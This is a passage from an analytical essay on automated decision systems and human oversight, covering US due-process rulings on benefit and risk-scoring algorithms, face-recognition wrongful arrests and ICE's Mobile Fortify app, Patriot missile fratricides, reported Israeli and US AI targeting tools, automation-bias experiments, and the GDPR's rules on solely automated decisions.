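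The Idaho ruling went further than the one in Arkansas because it found that the formula itself was flawed, which an emergency rule could not have fixed. Proving this required much more evidence, including experts who could analyze the formula, and the case took about five years from the first complaint to a settlement in 2017.

Arkansas later faced a due process case over a replacement algorithm. Three people had asked to keep their care while they appealed against cuts, as the rules allowed, but the state stopped it for two or three months. The state called this a mistake. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let their claims proceed in *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, their lawyers' account, reports that the state then settled for almost $500,000 and promised clearer reasons for cuts and a better appeals process.

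### Why Wisconsin allowed risk scores at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the company would not reveal how it weighed the factors and because the score described groups of offenders rather than him individually. He also objected that the tool used his sex as a factor.

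In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records used in his COMPAS score. More importantly, the judge had other information, was free to disagree with the score, and had said he would have passed the same sentence without it. But the court held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry warnings that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that studies had raised questions about how the tool classified minority offenders.

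This ruling gives critics the most support. The court accepted a secret formula because a person stood between it and the defendant, so its reasoning depends on what that person does with the score. In Virginia, scores measurably changed sentences even though judges were free to set their own. A judge's belief that he would have decided the same way without the score is also weak evidence, given how many analysts in Anthropic's trial adopted an AI agent's choices and considered the result their own. The written warning may help, but a prompt to "Verify" made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's simulator.

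On the other hand, Loomis would have understood little more about a judge's unaided hunch that he was dangerous. Requiring judges to give independent reasons at least gives an appeal court something to examine. Disclosing the risk score's weights as well would have been the better remedy, because Loomis's lawyer could then have shown whether a single wrong answer had moved him from medium to high risk.

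### How people get on and off the No Fly List

People, not software, choose the names on the No Fly List. An agency such as the FBI nominates someone, and analysts at the government's screening centre decide whether there is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is a terrorist and whether they also meet narrower criteria, such as posing a threat to an aircraft. Computers then compare passengers' details with the list, and airline staff must turn away anyone who matches.

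An early mistake can therefore have lasting effects. In 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and accidentally nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, for the no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. A judge established the agent's mistake only in 2014, after a trial that the government had spent years trying to avoid.

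Travellers who complained about being on the no-fly list used to receive a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. Thirteen American citizens and residents challenged this procedure in *Latif v. Holder*, and in June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, Anna Brown, ruled that it violated due process. Applying the *Mathews* test, she found that the plaintiffs had a strong interest in being able to travel abroad and in their reputations, and that the risk of error was high because they could not rebut allegations they had not been told about. She accepted that national security was a compelling interest, but held that it did not justify refusing to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list or why.

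Brown ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, and to give those on it enough unclassified information about the reasons to respond. The government could withhold details that would endanger national security and did not have to hold a live hearing. It then told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. It also changed its procedure so that other Americans who are refused boarding can find out on request whether they are on the list, and may receive a summary of the reasons. In 2019 a federal appeals court held in *Kashem v. Barr* that the new procedure was adequate for the plaintiffs who remained on the list, even though the government had kept some of its reasons and evidence secret.

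*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned whether the government could end a lawsuit over the no-fly list by taking the plaintiff off it. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued in 2013. He alleged that FBI agents in Sudan had offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing was left to decide. It promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the promise did not rule out listing him again for the same sort of conduct, such as attending a particular mosque. The ruling allowed the suit to continue, more than ten years after Fikre filed it, but did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

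### Old principles, late remedies

Apart from *Loomis*, these US rulings mostly applied rules about notice, reasons and public consultation that predate the software, and judges seldom asked less of an agency because a computer had done the work. Yeung concludes from Arkansas, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal that existing legal frameworks are not fit for purpose, but that is too strong as a description of US legal doctrine.

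The criticism is stronger as a description of who benefits from these lawsuits. The agency in Bauserman's case cleared him three weeks after he sued. Arkansas restored care to the three claimants in its case after they sued or their lawyer called, according to the appeals opinion on Justia. The government removed Fikre from the No Fly List while his case was pending. Agencies may look harder at a file when a lawyer is involved. Whatever the reason, someone with the same complaint and no lawyer would probably have waited longer. Correcting one plaintiff's case can also end a lawsuit before it helps anyone else, though *Fikre* makes that tactic harder to use.

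How quickly people got relief depended largely on whether a judge would freeze the decision while the case continued. The temporary orders in Arkansas and Idaho protected people's care before the main dispute was settled. Claimants in Michigan often learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds, and by then there was little left to freeze. Adequate notice therefore gives people time to go to court as well as a chance to reply in writing.

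A ruling from August 2025 could make that time more important. Gillian Filyaw argued that Nebraska's notice ending her Medicaid coverage explained too little. Her case did not concern software, but automated systems send the same kind of notice. States are generally immune from suit in federal court, although people can sue officials to stop a continuing violation of federal law. The Eighth Circuit held that Filyaw had not alleged a continuing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. The same court had let the Arkansas claimants proceed in 2022, when they faced a new assessment every year.

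In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), Filyaw asks the US Supreme Court to decide whether a claim that officials are depriving someone of property without due process counts as a continuing violation. If it does not, a state that ends a person's benefits with one defective letter may be safer from a federal lawsuit than a state that reassesses her every year. She could still appeal within the state's own system if the letter gave her enough information to do so.

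## Face recognition in police and immigration arrests

Someone arrested because of a face search loses their liberty immediately and can dispute the match only afterwards, whereas someone who receives a defective benefits letter may have a few weeks to answer it. American police have arrested several innocent people this way, although their own rules usually allow them to treat a match only as a lead. Federal immigration agents can now run face searches on their phones, and it is disputed whether they may reject the result.

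### How a face search finds a suspect

The software finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a long list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It compares this list with the list for every face in a database, such as one of driving licence photos, and returns the most similar faces, closest first. An examiner usually looks through these candidates and picks one or none.

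A ranking has a top candidate even when the culprit is not in the database. An agency can set a minimum similarity score, but a high one will exclude the right person if the picture is poor, and a low one will let in more strangers. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If the software wrongly accepts one stranger in a million, a search of 50,000 faces will produce a false match about one time in 20, and a search of 250 million will produce about 250 false matches.

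Police often test a face recognition match by showing a witness the man's photo among five others. If she picks him, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose a witness to a theft would pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time, and the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty before she sees the photos. An innocent man suspected because he had the stolen goods probably looks no more like the thief than the other five do, so she might pick him 10% of the time. In that case, her choice raises the chance of guilt to 89%. But an innocent man found by searching millions of faces may look much more like the thief than the other five do, so she might pick him 60% of the time. Her choice then raises the chance of guilt to only 57%.

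The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recommend that local police treat candidates from a face recognition search as leads, not as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. This is also the most common principle in state and local rules, according to Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released*. But if a witness picks the same person, a detective can say that the search was not the *sole* basis, even though the search result and the witness's choice rest on the same resemblance.

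### Two wrongful arrests

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through a face search and sent Detroit's police an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the software had ranked this photo only ninth. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams from a set of photos. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

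The police had good reasons to doubt the match. The search report carried a warning that it was not a positive identification or probable cause, and the contractor knew no more about the thief's face than anyone else who watched the video. The police had not checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. By his account, he held the picture of the thief beside his face during the interview, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The police still held him until that evening.

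Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000. Under the settlement, its police need independent evidence to arrest someone identified by a face search, even if a photo line-up followed the search. A rule that only bars using a face search as the "sole" basis for an arrest would still allow an arrest based on a search and a line-up.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. A face recognition search using blurry video had returned six candidates, and she picked Williams from a photo line-up. The New York Times later reported that she had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighing 160 pounds. Williams was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. Location data from his phone, which investigators had not obtained, put him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in custody, and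 prosecutors dropped the case in July.

Both arrests look like the commission errors in Skitka's experiments, since the detectives had evidence against the match and nobody had ordered them to believe it. However, detectives can also fixate on a suspect named in an anonymous tip. To show that the software made them less careful, researchers would have to compare how often detectives check alibis after a face search and after a similarly reliable tip.

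By January 2025, The Washington Post had found eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after face searches. Basic checks could have ruled out most of them as suspects. An error rate cannot be calculated from these cases because nobody knows how many arrests follow face searches. The count is also incomplete, because police do not always disclose that they used a search, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never learn of it.

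### What Mobile Fortify shows an agent

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, have used an app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the app can capture a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents. It sends them to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems look for matches in government records. The magazine Reason reports that those records include photos taken when people enter or leave the country. The app can show an agent a person's name, date of birth, immigration number and any deportation order, according to 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*.

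A leaked email quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* told ICE officers to use the agency's facial recognition app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps their photos for 15 years even if they are citizens, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App*.

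The most serious claim about the app comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. In a statement quoted by the news site Common Dreams, he said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app identified the person as an alien. This is a second-hand account, not the text of an order, and Thompson opposes the app and has introduced a bill about mobile biometrics. He did not say that officers were required to ignore the certificate.

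DHS's own inventory describes the app's results as "possible matches", which is hard to reconcile with "definitive". 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, from a CBP official's testimony, that in an Oregon case the app gave two different wrong names for the same detained woman. One case does not show how often the app is wrong, but it shows that a match does not settle who someone is. WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* made the same point from government records.

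Asked about face scanning for NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), DHS replied that its methods were constitutional and that ICE used technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". That reply does not address the birth certificate. The department could argue that a birth certificate has no photo and so does not prove that its holder is the person named. That would justify checking further, for example by comparing fingerprints, but not ignoring the certificate.

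### Deference, orders and arrest targets

Suppose agents stop Luis, who was born in Texas and has his birth certificate with him. The app matches his face to a man of similar age who has a deportation order, and an agent arrests him.

If the agent was free to believe the certificate but barely looked at it because the app had already given her an answer, that would be automation bias. Or her supervisor may have told her that the app overrides documents, in which case she might have arrested Luis even though she thought he was a citizen. She might also have had doubts but needed another arrest that day. Luis would be arrested in all three cases, and the arrest report might be the same.

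Thompson's account, if accurate, suggests that agents were officially allowed to ignore contrary evidence. That permission would make careless agents more common, but it would not force careful ones to arrest anyone. Reason writes that the app helps meet arrest quotas imposed by President Trump. Stephen Miller, a White House adviser, said in May 2025 that the administration wanted at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day, though government lawyers later told a court that ICE had no such quota. A target would give agents a reason not to check the app's results even if they distrusted it.

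ICE could help separate these causes by recording what documents each person offered and how the agent responded. If agents often released people whose papers contradicted a match, neither blind trust nor a strict order could be widespread. If they rarely did, investigators would need to see the agents' instructions and find out what happened to agents who had released someone.

Mobile Fortify can also work in a citizen's favour. *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026) describes a 23-year-old citizen whom federal agents stopped on his way home from a gym in Chicago. He was carrying no identification. By his account, the agents handcuffed him and photographed his face, and one later said that he did have papers. If they were using the app, as seems likely, it may have shortened his detention, though it had not given them a reason to stop him.

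### The dispute over "high-impact" AI

Since April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget has required US federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. Its policy *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its impact, train its users and monitor the results. They must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that had not complied by 3 April 2026 was supposed to stop using the tool, though its chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so Luis could not sue under it.

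The memorandum presumes that face recognition in law enforcement is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for what an agency does, though the agency can rebut this presumption in writing. Human review alone does not exempt a tool, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. A tool might be exempt if the decision rests on other grounds, since, according to a footnote, AI may form part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the decision.

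In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS argued that the AI only supported decisions. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a loophole. She argues that people cannot review an AI's output without being influenced by it, and that DHS has avoided the high-impact label for its immigration enforcement tools.

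DHS did label Mobile Fortify high-impact, but the safeguards came late. Eight months after agents began using the app, the department's inventory still listed its testing, impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress".

The charge is stronger against some other tools. One is ELITE, which helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS says it is not high-impact because it only produces addresses in a standard format. NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) reports that an ICE agent testified about an app that showed the likely home addresses of people targeted for deportation. Froude's other example is a border surveillance tower that, according to DHS, "merely alerts" agents when it detects what is probably a person.

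OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which the government's personnel office developed in consultation with OMB, tells agencies to ask what actually justifies a decision. If an official approves an AI's output without independently examining the record, the output is a principal basis even though a person signed. This hiring guidance does not bind immigration agents, but the same reasoning applies to them. If an agent arrests Luis because of the match, the match is a principal basis for the arrest. If ELITE finds the address of someone who already has a deportation order, the order justifies the arrest, but the address may be the only reason for going to that door. An outdated address could send armed agents to a stranger's home. DHS's argument is therefore stronger for the arrest than for the visit, and the memorandum covers "actions" as well as decisions.

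DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguards for high-impact tools. However, CBP downgraded an app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about the app's risks. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a status that exempts small, short trials from most of the rules, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the inventory whether a tool has become safer or only changed category.

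### Extending the scans to local police

Under its Task Force Model, ICE can authorise local police to make immigration arrests during their ordinary work. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give these officers their own face-scanning app. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, an internal privacy document gives the app's launch date as 24 September 2025 but also describes it as in development.

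The app would compare a face with more than 250 million government records. It would then display either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The document acknowledges that officers may scan citizens. The government would keep every photo for 15 years, and officers would not have to tell people they were being scanned. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR it was unclear whether officers would need any suspicion to scan someone.

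A local officer who receives only a code may be less likely than an ICE agent to read too much into a resemblance, but he would also be less able to notice a mistake. An agent who sees that the matching record belongs to a 60-year-old man can tell that the match is wrong if the person in front of her is 23. The local officer would have to rely on someone at ICE to catch the error.

It is not clear whether any local officer has the app. DHS declined to give NPR details in June. Ramm counted 2,067 agencies in the Task Force Model on 1 December 2026, up from 522 when ICE approved the privacy document. Ramm found no record that any of them had received the app and no report of a local officer scanning anyone.

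## Military targeting

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a computer that classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise every shot, whereas in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

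Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile crew saw on its screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It sent the radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and fired after receiving no reply.

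The crew had followed its training. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had really been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

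The British inquiry blamed several other factors. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and was much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the investigation found that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent.

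This is a weaker example of automation bias than it first appears, because the crew had little evidence within reach that contradicted the computer. The students in Skitka's simulator, by contrast, had a perfect gauge on the same screen. The army had also taught the crew to trust the system, so it was largely responsible for their misplaced trust.

### Two accounts of the second shooting

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre. The command centre and then a second battery made the same mistake. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered the launch. Their agreement was poor evidence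 if similar equipment had caused the same error at each site.

John Hawley, an army psychologist who led the service's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference, he writes, had created a false missile track. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a battery fired. The officer in charge then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its interceptor hit White's jet.

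In the official account, people believed the machine and decided to shoot, so more scepticism might have helped. In Hawley's account, nobody decided to shoot. A step that commanders had added to protect friendly aircraft set off the launch, and the officer needed to know what his own order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down were a tiny fraction of those flights, but they made up two of the 11 targets that Hawley counts. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, so the automation probably also saved lives.

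The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise one that is nearly always right. A general described the task to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper, and the army then reduced its crews' training and experience. He reports that training later included false alarms, but operators still made similar mistakes in tests when they met situations they had not practised.

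### What Lavender scored

In Gaza, the reported problem is how many people can become targets. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), an Israeli military system called Lavender gives residents a numerical score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly choose the score above which a person can become a target. If they lower that threshold, more people become potential targets even though their behavior hasn't changed.

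Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender. It relied partly on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a tool that it believes was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The software learns from people the military already suspects, then looks for others who resemble them. In a book, the head of the same intelligence unit suggests possible signs, such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones. But people in a war often change phones because they have lost one or fled their homes.

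This method, called positive unlabelled learning, also makes errors hard to count. The training data include suspected militants and many people about whom the military has reached no conclusion. If the software flags someone in the second group, it may have found a hidden militant or made a mistake, and only further investigation can show which.

The best-known claims about Lavender come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Abraham (2024) reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He also reports that in the first weeks the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence, although it knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each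 target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male.

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were there by mistake. Checking that each target was male would have removed any women but left every wrongly marked man. The list was of potential targets, so its size does not show how many people on it the military attacked.

Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about three weeks for 100 analysts working 60 hours a week. Half an hour may be too little to establish whether someone is a fighter, but the calculation suggests that a short review was at least partly a choice. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide before a missile would have arrived, whereas an army can investigate whether a man belongs to Hamas days before it knows where he will be on a given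 night.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives required analysts to verify each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike.

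The first part of this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Perhaps the IDF means that no system makes the final identification. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

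The second part concerns what analysts were supposed to do, while Abraham's sources described what they actually did. Both could be true if units ignored the directives. But his sources also said the army had approved the short cut, which contradicts the IDF's account. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own practice and should not be taken as an army-wide average. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept.

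On one account, commanders made the important judgement when they decided how much uncertainty to tolerate, before an analyst opened any file. If Abraham's sources are right, officers knew about the errors and had permission not to look for them. Neither account depends much on automation bias. An analyst who trusted the score too much would have made matters worse, but even a sceptical one would have needed time and a duty to check it.

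RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims without access to the systems. Records of how long analysts spent on each person, what they opened and how many people they rejected would help settle the dispute. It would also help if analysts who could not see the scores reinvestigated a random sample of the people on the list.

### What the law asks of a commander

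The law of war forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and if they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must presume so. They may not attack even a lawful target if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Suppose software gives a man named Sami a high score, and a commander is considering a strike on his home. At best, the score measures how closely Sami resembles known militants. It does not show whether he is a fighter, who else is at home, or what the military would gain by killing him. If he is a junior member who guards a warehouse, the advantage may be small. Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked low-ranking members too, and that the army usually attacked people at home at night, with their families present. A commander would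 have the most to weigh in such cases.

Commanders must judge a strike on the information available beforehand, as the IDF notes, not by its result, so the law does not require them to be right every time. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, found that its forces had killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, after mistaking him for an al-Qaeda target, but its investigation concluded that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM did not mention AI in its statement, and people make such mistakes without it.

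How much verification is feasible depends partly on the time available. A one-minute decision may be defensible when a missile seems to be approaching. If an army had days to investigate Sami and checked only his sex, it would be much harder to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify the target. An accurate score might justify investigating him first, but the army would still have a duty to investigate.

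American policy uses vaguer language. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. This makes sense for missile defence, where an operator who approves the automatic mode during a heavy attack may be exercising better judgement than one who insists on approving every shot. But the phrase does not specify how much time or information an operator needs. And because the directive is about weapons, it may not cover software that only recommends targets to an officer.

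Hawley's experience suggests that a vague standard may achieve little. Air defence systems had long required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in effect, whatever its designers intended.

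By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, under which states should train personnel to understand these systems and reduce the risk of automation bias. Experiments can test whether such training works.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

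People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. But the researchers measured background largely by asking people how familiar and experienced they were with AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's factual questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts.

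Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The researchers hypothesised that cadets might be more prone to automation bias, because officers expect to make fast decisions with machines, or less prone, because of their training. The results favoured the second hypothesis. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and performance during practice.

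Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a well-tested source as when it came from a less-tested one, while the comparison group treated the two almost the same. Relying more on well-tested advice is sensible, and it matters more than general suspicion of AI would.

The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, about 45%, and concludes that such rejection was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the percentages appear to include every easier round with AI advice, and to count anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. A cadet who was right from the start had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, so it provides little evidence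 about whether soldiers are too sceptical.

Automated systems may sometimes be more accurate than the people using them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification in favour of its own mistaken judgement.

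West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment did not test that. The cadets were already much better at the task, averaging 77% in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for these scores but could not adjust for every difference between the groups. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, and no commander was pressing them for more targets. The Patriot crews also had plenty of training, and they had learned from it to trust the system.

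### Faster targeting and more targets

The United States has since used AI decision support in a large war. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 20-person army unit using Maven had, before 2026, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Citing a March 2026 Bloomberg report, they write that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. They consider such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

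According to this account, commanders still made the decisions. The account omits how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected one, and it does not link any particular strike to an AI recommendation. Blaming Maven for a mistaken strike in that war would require evidence of how officers chose the target, because they could have relied on old intelligence or misread a photograph with or without the software.

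The case for these systems is that commanders with better information will kill fewer civilians. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. This is plausible for a single strike, since software that finds a recent report of a family sheltering in a building could lead a commander to call off an attack. But the statement includes no error rates for comparing strikes planned with and without the tools.

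Greater accuracy can also coincide with more deaths. Suppose analysts working by hand approve 1,000 targets, 8% of them by mistake. With software they approve 10,000, 4% of them by mistake. The error rate halves, but the number of mistaken targets rises from 80 to 400. Defenders of the software could reply that the extra strikes might shorten the war, or that an army without it would have bombed more indiscriminately. Both may be true, but the lower error rate does not prove either claim.

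OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported in mid-December that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza since 7 October, or over 300 a day, and that the military said it used AI to select many of them. The system, called the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender scores people. The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted by NZ Herald, found that the Gospel could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets, which let the bombing continue without interruption.

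Software that speeds up the assembly of target files can make review far more careful or far more hurried, depending on how many targets commanders decide they want each day. Suppose 50 analysts each work eight hours a day, and software cuts the time they need to assemble a file from two hours to ten minutes. Before, with an hour to check each file, they could finish about 133 a day. With the software, they could keep to that number and spend nearly three hours checking each file, or produce 1,200 files a day and spend ten minutes checking each one.

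## Laws that require a human decision-maker

European lawmakers tried to guarantee a human decision-maker long before machine learning became common. A French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour on the basis of a computer-generated profile. The European Union now has two general laws on the subject, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, and Britain has its own version of the GDPR. These laws would do little to protect people on a military target list, because the AI Act exempts military systems and data protection law gives governments wide exemptions for defence and national security.

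### The loophole in "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The third exception matters most to governments because a parliament could use it to let a computer stop someone's benefit payment, provided the statute protected that person's interests.

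A benefits office might also avoid Article 22 without a new statute by having a clerk confirm the computer's decisions to stop benefits, one every 12 seconds. If the clerk's click means the decision is no longer *solely* automated, Maria loses the protection of Article 22 even though nobody has read the nurse's letter.

Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in their joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, which warn organisations not to fabricate human involvement. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The clerk clearly fails this test. It is harder to classify an officer who has full authority and enough time but trusts the computer and seldom looks further.

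### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed the loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose the weights it used. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

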